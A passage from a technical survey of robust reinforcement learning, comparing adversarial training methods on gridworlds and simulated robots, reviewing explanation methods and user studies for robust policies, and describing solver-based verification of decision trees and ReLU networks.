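| DynamicObstacles | None | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| | Uniform noise | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| | Adversary | −0.49 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

In DynamicObstacles, PPO and LRPG both scored 0.91 without disturbance. Uniform noise cut PPO's score to 0.23 and LRPG's to 0.77. Against an adversary, SA-PPO scored higher than LRPG in all three gridworlds, most clearly in LavaCrossing (0.82 versus 0.50).

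Each method therefore did best against the kind of disturbance it had trained for. The Gaussian column is a fairer test of the claim that a designer need not know the real noise. In DynamicObstacles, agents trained with Gaussian noise scored 0.61 under uniform noise, well above PPO but below the 0.77 of agents trained with uniform noise. Both kinds of noise add random errors to the codes, so the test gives little evidence of how the agents would handle communication delays or a frozen sensor.

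The comparison with SA-PPO also has a weakness. Jarne Ornia and colleagues tried three weights for SA-PPO's penalty and picked the best result for each score. The SA-PPO column may therefore combine results from different policies, with no single policy achieving all of them.

LRPG helped less when the underlying algorithm was A2C. In LavaCrossing, A2C scored 0.06 against the adversary without LRPG and 0.04 with it. The version that penalises the noise disadvantage did best under uniform noise in DynamicObstacles, scoring 0.56 compared with 0.43 for the standard penalty. In LavaCrossing it scored slightly lower than the standard penalty, 0.76 compared with 0.78.

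The experiments do not show whether the tolerance works as intended. Every run set it to 0.99 times the estimated best return, a puzzling value that the extended version of the paper repeats without explanation. In LavaCrossing, where the best score was 0.95, this tolerance would allow undisturbed scores to fall to about 0.01, while a tolerance of 1% would allow them to fall only to 0.94. LRPG scored 0.93, a small loss, but without runs at other tolerances it is unclear whether the tolerance kept the loss small or whether a larger tolerance would have made the policy more robust.

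### Worst-case training on simulated robots

Return without disturbance fell much more when Li and colleagues trained PPO against the strongest adversary their program could find for the current policy. This worst-case training cut that return by 32% on Hopper and 72% on HalfCheetah, with Walker2d and Ant in between. But it raised the lowest return under attack on every robot, for instance from −213 to 1079 on HalfCheetah.

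Such a loss is surprising given the theorem that optimal and robust policies coincide when no permitted misreading changes the optimal action. Li and colleagues attribute it to policy-gradient training, which stops where the slope of the return is zero, possibly at a minor peak. They prove under smoothness assumptions that worst-case training also approaches a point with zero slope, but they do not establish how high the return is there. The approach is subject to an error that depends on how well the program finds the adversary.

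A strong adversary barely lowers the return of a robust policy but sharply lowers that of a fragile one. If the route from a poor robust policy to a good one leads through fragile policies, the adversary turns that part of the route into a valley. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Return | Poor robust policy | Fragile policy on the way | Good robust policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without an adversary | 1000 | 3000 | 5000 |
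| With the strongest adversary | 900 | 200 | 4000 |
| With a weaker adversary | 950 | 1500 | 4500 |

In training against the strongest adversary, the return starts at 900 and would have to fall to 200 before rising to 4000, so training stays at the poor policy. With the weaker adversary, the return rises throughout. It also rises without an adversary, but training could then end at some other fragile policy with a high return.

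In a toy environment with two states, Li and colleagues found that about a third of the starting policies ended at a poor peak of this kind. They also constructed an environment in which a single policy connects two parts of the set of robust policies, so training that stays within the set can cross between them only through that policy. The evidence for real tasks is less direct, because nobody can inspect the whole landscape of a robot's neural network. But if the explanation is right, training against a weaker adversary should often improve both the undisturbed return and the return under attack.

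### BARPO

Li and colleagues test this prediction with BARPO (bilevel adversarially robust policy optimization). Its adversary picks the misreading that changes the action probabilities most, rather than the one that lowers the return most. SA-PPO penalises such changes directly, whereas BARPO trains on the resulting return, so it does not penalise harmless changes. The full version, BAR-PPO, also gives some weight to the undisturbed return.

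The table shows the undisturbed return first, then the lowest average return under the six attacks:

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 3081 / 79 | 4662 / 336 | 5048 / −213 | 5381 / −3107 |
| Worst-case training | 2101 / 1001 | 2095 / 1270 | 1412 / 1079 | 1709 / 1648 |
| SA-PPO | 3518 / 1286 | 4875 / 997 | 4780 / 1443 | 5367 / 2355 |
| RADIAL | 3254 / 993 | 2531 / 426 | 4739 / 1327 | 4358 / 2364 |
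| WocaR | 3629 / 1171 | 4226 / 1064 | 4723 / 2270 | 4069 / 1830 |
| BAR-PPO | 3684 / 1340 | 4732 / 2699 | 4837 / 3181 | 5024 / 2825 |

BAR-PPO's undisturbed return ranged from 7% below PPO's on Ant to 20% above it on Hopper. Its lowest return under attack was higher than that of any other method in the table on all four robots. Its lead over SA-PPO on Hopper was small compared with the variation between episodes, but on Walker2d its lowest return was more than twice that of any other method.

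Even without the extra weight on undisturbed return, BARPO beat worst-case training on both measures on every robot. On HalfCheetah, its undisturbed return was about 156% higher and its lowest return under attack about 209% higher. These gains support the explanation that the strongest adversary had kept training stuck at poor policies.

BAR-PPO's results also show that a learned attack is not necessarily the strongest. On Hopper, the learned SA-RL attack lowered BAR-PPO's return to 1728, while the simpler RS attack lowered it to 1340. SA-RL's adversary could have chosen the same false observations as RS, so its training must have failed to find them, which shows that adversary training can get stuck, as policy training can.

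### Is the trade-off inherent?

A trade-off is inherent if no policy can have both a high undisturbed return and a high worst-case return. The losses from worst-case training do not show that the trade-off is inherent. On HalfCheetah, worst-case training lost 72% of the undisturbed return and reached only 1079 under attack, while BAR-PPO reached 3181 under the same attacks with an undisturbed return of 4837. Most of the loss was therefore due to a failure of training. SA-PPO, a method from 2020, is further evidence of this, since its undisturbed return was within about 5% of PPO's or higher on all four robots.

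A simple change to worst-case training supports the same conclusion. When Li and colleagues added the undisturbed return to the training objective but kept the strongest adversary, the undisturbed return on HalfCheetah rose from 1412 to 4997, while the lowest return under attack stayed at about 1090. Training only for the worst case had therefore reduced the undisturbed return by more than two-thirds without improving the lowest return under attack.

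Among the better policies, there was still some conflict between return without disturbance and return under attack. On Walker2d, BARPO without the extra weight on undisturbed return earned about 4270 undisturbed and 3470 under the worst attack. Adding the weight changed these returns to 4732 and 2699, an 11% gain undisturbed and a loss of about 22% under attack. Better training might remove this conflict too, or the conflict might be inherent in the task. Experiments can refute a claimed trade-off by producing a better policy, if the test attacks are strong enough, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

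The results also do not confirm that the optimal policy is fully robust on these robots. BAR-PPO kept between 36% and 66% of its return under the worst attack, whereas the theorem predicts no loss. However, the tests do not meet the theorem's conditions, because the attacks can use any misreading within the budget and PPO is not optimal on Hopper, where several robust methods beat it undisturbed. PPO's return of 5048 on HalfCheetah is also well below the 9745 that *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* reports for TD3, an ordinary algorithm, although simulator versions may differ. Nominal loss can therefore be far smaller when measured against PPO than against J*.

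### Disturbed actions

Experiments with disturbed actions gave similar results. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning* compares TD3 with an older method that trains a policy together with an adversary that disturbs its actions. Without disturbance, the older method earned a reward of 705 on Ant, compared with 5548 for TD3, and 1461 on HalfCheetah, compared with 9745 for TD3.

The paper's own method, OA-TD3, learns the ordinary Q-function and a second one that assumes the worst permitted change to every later action, and uses both to improve the policy. It does not train a separate adversary. On HalfCheetah without disturbance, its return was 12,088, higher than TD3's. Under the strongest attack, the returns on HalfCheetah were 3,228 for OA-TD3 and 2,941 for TD3, and on Ant they were 2,853 and 719.

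The two Q-functions can push the policy's weights in conflicting directions. The method detects a conflict when the dot product of the gradients g and h is negative, and then replaces g with

g − (g · h / ‖h‖²) h

and h in the same way. Suppose the gradient for return is (1, 0) and the gradient for robustness is (−1, 1). Their average is (0, 0.5), which does nothing for return. The corrected gradients are (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and their average, (0.25, 0.75), improves both objectives for a small enough step. Without this correction, the undisturbed return fell on all four robots tested, and on Hopper it fell slightly below TD3's. Part of the apparent trade-off can thus come from how a program combines two objectives.

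The designer still has to choose the relative weight of the two Q-functions and the size of the disturbances in training. The experimenters tuned both for each task, so a designer may get worse results before tuning them.

### How strong a training attack should be

A fixed attack budget can be too large in one state and too small in another. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a robot crossing a narrow bridge. In open terrain, an attack can hide almost everything from the robot without lasting harm. On the bridge, the same attack makes crossing impossible, and the robot learns nothing from failing every time. If another route is nearly as good, however, strong attacks near the bridge are useful because they teach the robot to avoid it.

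The proposed solution limits how much the attack may destroy. For every state x and action u, the best policy for the attacked environment must still be able to achieve

Q_attack(x, u) ≥ Q_worst(x, u) + α [Q_nominal(x, u) − Q_worst(x, u)]

where α is between 0 and 1. If the nominal value is 100, the worst-case value is 20 and α is 0.6, the attack must leave a value of at least 68 within reach. α = 1 permits only attacks that leave the full nominal value achievable, and α = 0 permits the worst case.

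The choice of α determines when the policy gives up nominal return for robustness. Against the worst attack of this kind, a safer action replaces the nominally better one roughly when its worst-case gain exceeds α/(1 − α) times its nominal loss. At α = 0.6, the safer action must gain more than 1.5 units of worst-case return for each unit of nominal return it loses. Unlike the tolerance ε, this rule does not cap the total nominal loss.

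The best policy for an attacked robot is unknown during training, so the practical version uses a delayed copy of the current policy instead. A learned Q-function predicts the return the robot would still get under each attack strength, and the program uses these predictions to set the strength in each state. The guarantee in the definition therefore holds only approximately.

In tests on HalfCheetah, agents trained at one fixed attack strength coped with attacks of that strength but not with much weaker or stronger ones. Training with random strengths gave broader protection, and reward-preserving attacks with α = 0.6 gave higher returns both with and without disturbance. The evidence is still thin, since it covers only one robot, three training runs per setting, and attacks on observations. But it suggests that evaluations like those on Hopper, where every attack had the same budget, could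 mislead, because a policy can do well at that budget and fail at half of it.

### Natural changes and broader benchmarks

Images can differ from those in training in more ways than small changes to each pixel. If a lamp makes a whole scene slightly brighter, every pixel may change by more than 1/255, although a person would hardly notice. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) compared policies under natural changes like this. Across a wide range of settings, adversarially trained policies, including those whose training methods came with a certificate of robustness, were less robust than ordinary ones.

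Korkmaz's conclusion that the effort put into such policies has been misdirected goes too far for a system whose main threat is an attacker who can make only small pixel changes, because the protection there is real. But the result is serious for a camera that faces changing light, where the policy may earn a lower return when undisturbed and also lose robustness to the disturbance that actually occurs. A certificate for small pixel changes would not reveal this. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes studies of these drawbacks for offering no method to explain where the vulnerabilities come from.

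Newer benchmarks test a wider range of disturbances. *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 216 task settings for testing the robustness of simulated robot hands that play the piano. Like the earlier *Robust Gymnasium*, it can disturb observations, actions, rewards and the physical environment, separately or together. In tests with PPO, errors in the actions and in the starting position of the hands did the most damage, and protecting only the observations would not have addressed either. Changes in gravity and friction generally mattered less.

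Algorithms built for robustness did not always do better. When two hands played *Clair de Lune* under random disturbances to actions or rewards, the ordinary algorithm SAC was among the best, and EPPO, one of the robust methods, was the weakest overall. Xu and colleagues also found that current algorithms struggle with difficult pieces even without disturbance. On such pieces, the score can drop only slightly under disturbance because it was already low.

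## Explaining to people how a robust policy differs: methods and user studies

Returns measure how well a robust policy performs with and without disturbance, but not what it does differently. An engineer who has to approve the policy will want to know when it acts differently, why, and what each difference loses or protects. Jarne Ornia and colleagues use "explainability" to mean a limit on nominal loss, which covers only the total loss.

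In the two-state example, the policy that always plays L differs from the optimal policy only when the sensor shows B. It plays L there because the true state may be A. Playing L loses 1 if the state is B and saves 10 if it is A. A person can work this out by hand for a table with two entries, but a neural network with hundreds of inputs requires a program that finds and describes the differences.

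People mostly ask for explanations that compare one choice with another. In a study reported in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), the vast majority of users' questions about computer-generated plans took the form "why did you do this rather than that?" For a robust policy, the obvious comparison is between its action and the one the original policy would have chosen.

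### Finding the situations where two policies disagree

A short video of a policy's most important decisions can show how it behaves. The algorithm HIGHLIGHTS selects states where the choice of action matters most, for instance those with the largest gap between the two highest Q-values. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, argue that such videos are poorly suited to comparing policies, because two good policies often choose the same action in these states. In the two-state example, a mistake loses 10 in A and only 1 in B, so HIGHLIGHTS would show state A for both the optimal policy and the policy of always playing L. Both play L there, so the viewer would see no difference.

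Amitai and Amir's own algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, searches for differences directly:

1. One policy, the Leader, controls a simulation. At every step, the program also computes the action that the other policy, the Disagreer, would take.
2. When the two actions differ, the program saves the state and lets the Disagreer take over for a few steps (5 in a video game, 10 in a driving simulator).
3. The program records where the Disagreer ended up, returns to the saved state and lets the Leader continue.
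4. After ten episodes the policies swap roles, because the Leader determines which states the simulation reaches.
5. The program ranks the disagreements and turns the top five into a video that shows both policies on the same screen.

The ranking compares the states that the two policies reach at the end of a disagreement. The value of each end state is the sum of both policies' estimates, rescaled to a common range, and the importance of the disagreement is the difference between the two values. This filters out harmless disagreements, such as whether to overtake on the left or the right, but it also ignores reward collected along the way. In the two-state example, actions do not affect later states, so the ranking would depend on chance even though every disagreement in B reduces the reward by 1. A designer could fix this by adding the rewards from the intervening steps.

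Comparing a robust policy with its predecessor also requires running the simulation both with and without disturbances, to show what the new behaviour sacrifices under normal conditions and what it protects when disturbances occur. If the actions are continuous, the designer must also set a threshold below which a difference does not count.

*Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) collects disagreements in the same way and uses the resulting end states to infer which outcomes each policy prefers. This partly explains why the policies differ.

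### Splitting a Q-value into named parts

A Q-value is a single number, so it cannot show whether a car braked to avoid a collision or to save fuel. But many reward functions are sums of meaningful parts. For example, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations* (Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, 2025) trains power-grid controllers using a reward with one part for keeping the grid running, one for avoiding overloaded lines and one for the cost of changing power output. Reward decomposition trains a separate Q-function Q_c for each part c, and the ordinary Q-value is the sum of these Q-functions' values.

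To explain why a policy prefers action a to action b in state x, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, compute the difference for each part:

Δ_c(x, a, b) = Q_c(x, a) − Q_c(x, b)

A full list of many parts can overwhelm a reader, so they also define a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Suppose braking is better than keeping speed by 5 for collisions, 3 for comfort and 1 for fuel, but worse by 4 for travel time and 2 for holding up traffic. The disadvantages total 6. The advantage for collisions does not outweigh them alone, but the advantages for collisions and comfort together do, so the explanation includes only these two.

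The parts are informative only if training estimates them correctly. An older method, HRA, trains each Q-function as if the policy would pursue only that part of the reward from then on. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it in a small grid world where they could compute the exact values. The HRA agent stayed directly below a treasure, walking into a wall until the episode ended. Its Q-function for gold was trained as if the agent would collect gold later, and its Q-function for treasure as if the agent would take the treasure. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode and ruled out the gold, so the sum of the Q-values was highest for walking into the wall.

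Their own method, drQ, first finds the next action with the highest total Q-value, then updates every part assuming the policy takes this action. They prove that the parts converge to the correct values when the Q-functions are stored as tables. Their experiments used methods based on Q-learning, but *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) extends the idea to a broad class of actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy together with an estimate of its value.

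### Explanations that include the disturbance

Ordinary reward decomposition cannot explain why a robust policy plays L when the sensor shows B. Let the reward in the two-state example consist of a task part, which is 1 for the right action, and a damage part, which is −9 for playing R in A. If the sensor is accurate, playing L in B loses 1 of task reward and gains nothing. The reason for the choice appears only when the calculation includes misreadings. This table shows the average advantage of L over R when the sensor shows B:

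| Error rate | Task | Damage | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 5% | −0.9 | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| 20% | −0.6 | +1.8 | +1.2 |

*RAISE* (*Electronics*, 2026) applies this idea to disturbed actions. The environment executes a blend of 90% of the policy's action and 10% of an adversary's. Training produces a robust policy, an adversary and one Q-function for each part of the reward. To explain a choice, the program computes the adversary's action in the current state, blends it into both the chosen action and the alternative, and compares the Q-values of the two blended actions for each part of the reward.

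The paper tests this on a point mass that has to reach a goal between two cliffs. The robust policy keeps well away from the edge, whereas an ordinarily trained one moves along it. At the start, the explanation for the robust action is almost entirely about the cliff. Leaving the adversary out of the calculation changed the explanation in three of the five states tested. In one of these, the main reason switched from the goal to the cliff. In the other two, both close to the goal, every part of the reward favoured the ordinary policy's action, so none could explain the robust one.

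This supports the paper's conclusion that ignoring worst-case disturbances can invalidate an explanation, but five states are a small sample. The results for a Hopper robot with doubled mass are less convincing. The explanation is that the robust policy is better at staying upright but uses more energy. The advantage in staying upright is clear (0.78 on a scale where the absolute differences sum to 1), but the energy disadvantage averages only 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.25 over five runs, so it may be noise.

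The method also gave no explanation in 35% to 45% of the states tested along the robust policy's path, because the robust Q-functions rated the ordinary policy's action above the robust policy's own. In 70% to 85% of these cases the two actions were nearly tied, so an explanation would have meant little. In the remaining cases, roughly 5% to 14% of all states tested, the Q-functions clearly contradicted the policy they were supposed to explain. Explanations were also doubtful in states that the robust policy rarely visits, and a large disturbance is likely to produce such states.

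Comparing reward parts also assumes that training changed the policy to protect reward. SA-PPO and LRPG penalise reactions to the sensor even when those reactions do no harm. In the two-state example with an error rate of 5%, such a penalty can make a policy play L when the sensor shows B, although the total in the table is negative. The correct explanation is then that training penalised sensitivity to the sensor, and that the change loses more reward than it protects. Giving damage as the reason would wrongly imply that the policy was changed to protect reward.

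### Stating the trade-off between objectives

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) compares whole policies to show what is lost by choosing one over another, which an explanation of single actions does not reveal. In the paper's example, a robot has to cross a building quickly without hitting obstacles or disturbing people in private areas. The planner minimises a weighted sum of travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness.

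For each objective, the program looks for another policy that does noticeably better on it and is Pareto efficient across all the objectives. It finds this alternative by solving an optimisation problem with a limit on that objective, and it allows only deterministic policies because they are easier to describe. It then fills in a text template to explain what the alternative would improve, what it would worsen, and that the improvement is not worth the deterioration. For instance, the explanation may be that a robot's route could be 5 minutes shorter, but this is not worth a rise of 0.4 in the expected number of collisions. If no policy can improve an objective, the explanation is that the objective already has its best possible value.

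Nominal and worst-case return can serve as the two objectives. In Xu and Mannor's machine-replacement problem, such an explanation of the maximin policy would be that the ordinary policy has an expected cost 1.97 lower but a worst-case cost 3.60 higher. The owner can then judge whether the protection is worth the higher expected cost. However, Sukkerd and colleagues' program needs an exact model of the environment with a manageable number of states. For a large network, a designer would have to train the alternatives and could only estimate their returns through simulations and attacks.

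The two-state example is small enough for an exact explanation that covers the situation, the reason and the cost:

> When the sensor shows B, this policy plays L, while the optimal policy plays R. If the state is B, playing L gives up a reward of 1. If the state is A and the sensor has misread it, R earns −9 and L earns 1. Playing L instead of R raises the average return only if the sensor misreads more than 1 state in 11. With an accurate sensor, it lowers the return by 0.5 per step.

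The threshold is the most useful part for the owner, who may know the sensor's error rate but not the policy's training history. The threshold also depends on how common the two states are. If A occurred in only one step out of ten, always playing L would be the better choice only at error rates above 47%. An explanation that listed the possible losses without these frequencies would make the robust policy look better than it is.

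### Effects on choices and on confidence

Amitai and Amir tested their videos on 74 people recruited online. Each participant chose the better player in three pairs of agents that played Frogger, a game about crossing a road and a river. The agents' average scores were 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. For every pair, participants who saw disagreement videos chose correctly significantly more often than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS videos. Some viewers of HIGHLIGHTS thought the best agent was indecisive, probably because of a single clip in which the frog jumped back and forth between logs. The two groups did not differ significantly in confidence.

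The second study asked 45 participants which of two simulated drivers gave more weight to a trait such as speed or distance from other cars. Disagreement videos did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS videos in one comparison, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS video of one driver happened to show it only in the bottom lane. In another comparison they seemed to do worse, though not significantly. With only five clips per video, an unlucky selection can easily mislead the viewer.

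Sukkerd and colleagues found that explanations improved both choices and confidence. They gave 99 participants a price for each second of travel, each collision and each intrusion, and asked whether the robot's proposed route was the best one at those prices. Everyone saw the route and its expected results, and about half also saw an explanation of the trade-off. The explanation multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8. The paper also says that participants who saw it were 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which overstates the effect. For a typical participant and question, the regression implies that the explanation raised the chance of a correct answer from about 68% to 89% when the route was the best one, and from about 44% to 75% when it was not.

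Participants' confidence rose by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4. More worryingly, they were just as confident about routes that did not match their prices as about routes that did, although they judged the mismatched routes correctly far less often. They therefore could not have relied on their confidence to recognize that the robot had the wrong priorities.

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied a situation closer to the adoption of a robust policy. Participants corrected an agent's moves in a grid world, and the program updated the policy to match the corrections better. The experimenters told participants that an update could make the agent worse. One group was only notified of the update, which the program applied automatically. The others saw the old and new policies side by side and decided whether to keep the new one. They saw both policies on the same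 board they had just corrected, on a random board or on the board where the policies' scores differed most. Seeing the board with the largest difference significantly improved participants' ability to tell whether an update had helped, especially when it had done harm, and made them less inclined to assume that their feedback was always beneficial.

Showing people the case where two policies differ most could mislead them about a robustness change. In the two-state example, that case is one where the sensor misreads A, and always playing L earns 1 while the optimal policy earns −9. A viewer would probably choose always playing L, even with a sensor error rate of 2%, at which the optimal policy earns more on average. The demonstration would also have to show how often the sensor misreads A.

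Reward decomposition has had mixed results. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) showed 14 decisions by an agent in a strategy game to 124 people with no AI training. Participants saw bars for the parts of each Q-value, saliency maps (which highlight the inputs that most affect the output), both, or neither. Only those who saw both described the agent's strategy significantly better than those who saw neither. But the explanations did not reliably help people predict the agent's next move. For three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best, apparently because some people tried to use all the information at once.

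*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies in which participants had to work out the priorities of agents that drove on a highway or played Pacman. Reward bars helped in both settings, and HIGHLIGHTS summaries helped in Pacman. Combining the two was most useful when the agents' priorities differed only slightly.

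*ACTER* (2024) showed people simulated car crashes along with counterfactual explanations, which describe changes that would have avoided the outcome, but these did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the failures. People's ratings also don't reliably identify the explanations that help. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), a new type of summary improved participants' answers about how several agents coordinated, but their ratings showed only a limited preference for it over the older format.

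### A study of agents under attack

In *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing explanations of a robustness change. Their agent has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker replaces some of its actions. They compare three patches that make the agent safer: AdvExRL, RRL-MF and SQRL. AdvExRL and RRL-MF use a separate safety policy that takes over when the estimated risk is too high, whereas SQRL trains one policy for both the task and safety.

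The study compared three explanations. The local one consists of estimates of future reward and risk for single actions. The global one is a graph that groups similar states and shows how the agent moves between the groups. The combined one, xSRL, adds the estimates to the graph and labels each action as serving the task or safety, where the patch allows this. Each of the nine combinations of patch and explanation had 30 participants, who had to identify the safer of two agents, one patched and one not. The table shows the share who chose correctly, with the share of high confidence ratings (4 or 5 out of 5) in brackets:

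| Patch | Local | Global | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvExRL | 40% (53%) | 83% (63%) | 70% (54%) |
| RRL-MF | 93% (72%) | 90% (45%) | 90% (62%) |
| SQRL | 77% (59%) | 80% (43%) | 83% (44%) |

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. High confidence ratings were more common with the local explanation of AdvExRL than with the global explanation of RRL-MF, even though 90% of people chose correctly with the global explanation and fewer than expected from guessing did so with the local one. The combined explanation had no consistent advantage over the graph alone.

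The study cannot show how much the explanations helped, because every group received one. Participants had also watched videos of the unpatched agent failing under attack and the patched agent succeeding, so they could have identified the safer agent from those alone. They did not have to judge how much performance the patch sacrificed when there was no attack. The other user studies described here did not test this either, because they compared agents with different skills or priorities rather than a policy before and after robust training. *RAISE* explains robust policies directly but reports no user study. The evidence that explanations help people decide whether robustness is worth the lost performance is therefore indirect, and Sukkerd and colleagues' study of trade-offs is probably the most relevant.

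### Whether explanations match the policy

An explanation can be clear and persuasive without reflecting what the network computes. Septon and colleagues make this objection to saliency maps, which a separate program produces after training. They prefer reward decomposition because the agent uses the separate Q-values to choose its actions. But they trained their agents with HRA, the method that produced misleading values in Juozapaitis and colleagues' tests. The bars for such an agent correctly show the Q-values behind its choice, but those values can be inaccurate predictions of future reward. Participants could still use them to identify the agents' priorities, but could not reliably estimate from them how much reward a robust action gives up.

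Accurate reward bars can also expose a fault in the agent. In Anderson and colleagues' game, the agent's Q-values included large penalties for attacking its own side, even for actions that attacked enemies. The agent had learned these values while exploring at random, when it sometimes hit friendly units. After training, it hit them only when it had no alternative. Only eight of the 124 participants noticed the agent's "paranoia" about attacking its own side, and all eight had seen the reward bars.

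Designers can test whether an explanation is faithful by using it to predict the policy's behaviour. Shefin and colleagues found that their graph predicted the agent's action correctly 63% of the time without an attack, 43% under attack and only 32% to 34% for the patched agents. The error in the estimated risk was below 33.5%, as they summarise it, for only one of the five agents they tested, and was 43% to 63% for the others. With the combined explanation, participants answered questions about patched agents correctly 77% of the time, compared with 60% for unpatched ones. The graph was least accurate for the agents that people seemed to understand best, so a user study cannot replace a test of faithfulness.

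Designers can test reward bars more directly by running the policy many times from the same state, adding up each part of the reward and comparing the averages with the bars. For a robust policy, the runs should include the disturbances that the explanation mentions. Videos of disagreements are recordings of the policies themselves, so the behaviour they show needs no such test, but the choice of clips can still mislead.

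A more thorough remedy is to control the machine with a policy that people can read, such as a small decision tree. The policy is then its own explanation, whereas a tree that only approximates a network can be as unfaithful as any other explanation. Replacing the network with a tree may also make the policy easier to check with a solver, but the tree may earn less reward, and the designer has to count that difference towards the nominal loss.

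## Solver proofs about single decisions

A small decision tree is easier to check than a neural network because it uses only a few comparisons to choose an action from the sensor reading. For either one, the designer first has to put the requirement into a form that a solver can check.

### From a requirement to a search

To prove that every input in a region leads to a permitted output, a solver searches the region for an input that leads to a forbidden one. Such an input is a counterexample, a specific sensor reading that an engineer can replay in the simulator. Solvers report "sat" (satisfiable) when a counterexample exists and "unsat" when none does, so the designer hopes for "unsat".

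Suppose the lidar robot from the first section stands in front of an obstacle, and sensor errors of up to 5 cm must not change its action. The region then contains all readings within 5 cm of the accurate one, and the forbidden outputs are those in which some other action scores at least as high as the original one. A stricter designer may require that the robot never drives forward when an obstacle is less than half a metre ahead. This region is much larger because it contains every reading with an obstacle that close, and the forbidden outputs are those in which "forward" scores highest. To write this requirement, the designer must know which action is wrong throughout the region.

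A policy with finitely many actions has zero robustness regret if proofs show that misreadings leave its action unchanged in every state the undisturbed policy can reach, because the disturbed policy then takes the same actions and visits the same states. In practice, designers check only a sample of states, which leaves the others unproven. Where a requirement lets the output shift slightly, small errors can still add up to an unsafe trajectory.

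### Extracting a decision tree with VIPER

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) trains a decision tree to imitate a network and then verifies the tree. Its algorithm, VIPER, first records states while the network controls the system. It labels each state with the network's action and fits a tree to these examples. The tree then controls the system and reaches new states, including some that the network would not reach. VIPER labels these with the network's actions too, fits a new tree to all the examples so far, and repeats. At the end it keeps the best tree.

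A small tree cannot copy every action of the network, so VIPER gives more weight to states where a mistake is serious. The weight of a state x is V(x) − min_u Q(x, u), the difference in value between the network's action and the worst one. In the two-state example, the weight would be 10 in A and 1 in B, so a tree too small to copy the network in both states would copy it in A. On a version of Pong where the policy receives positions and speeds instead of pictures, VIPER needed 769 nodes to match the network's perfect score, while imitation without the weights needed 7,967.

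Each leaf of such a tree corresponds to a box of readings. For example, a robot might brake if an obstacle is closer than 2 m and its own speed is above 1 m/s. If the true values are 3.5 m and 0.8 m/s, the distance reading has to be wrong by 1.5 and the speed reading by 0.2 before the robot brakes. The readings therefore cannot fall in this leaf's box while both errors are below 1.5. Bastani and colleagues compute this threshold by solving a small linear program for every leaf with a different action. The smallest threshold is the exact radius within which the action stays fixed.

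For the Pong tree this took just under 2.9 seconds per state, and the radii ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. Bastani and colleagues also ran Reluplex, a solver for networks, on a separately trained network at the same five states. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of them, even though they asked for the radius only to within 0.1, and did not finish the fifth within an hour.

On the more complex HalfCheetah robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4014, about 4% below the network's 4189, and was too large for anyone to read.

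Imitation can also introduce faults. In a simplified Pong with a single paddle, a 31-node tree played perfectly in tests, as did the network it imitated. The rules were simple enough to encode for the solver, so Bastani and colleagues could check whole games. The solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position. With either one more node in the tree or a slightly longer paddle, the solver proved that the tree never loses. For the real Atari game, the researchers had no model of the rules, so they could prove only the radii.

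### Exact methods for networks

Most of the networks that solvers handle well consist of ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). It is active if z is positive and inactive otherwise. For a fixed set of active units, the network is a linear function, and a linear program can answer the question. But different inputs activate different units. If 300 units can each be active or inactive, there are up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90.

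Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, avoids checking most of these cases. It treats a unit's sum and its output as two separate variables and first solves the linear part of the problem, ignoring the link between them. It then repairs units whose output differs from max(0, z), and splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only when repeated repairs fail. Marabou is its successor.

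Mixed-integer programming is another exact method. It adds a variable d for each unit, which is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if not. If z lies between a negative bound l and a positive bound h, the constraints

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ h·d,  y ≤ z − l(1 − d)

force the output y to equal z when d = 1 and 0 when d = 0. General optimisation software can then search for the input in the region at which the safe action has the smallest lead.

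All of these methods can take exponentially long because the problem is NP-hard, which can be shown by translating 3-SAT into it. In 3-SAT, the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds, for instance "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, this clause fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. The unit max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. To rule out inputs between 0 and 1, the network also computes x − max(0, 2x − 1) for each variable x, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes all these terms zero. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which is impossible unless P = NP.

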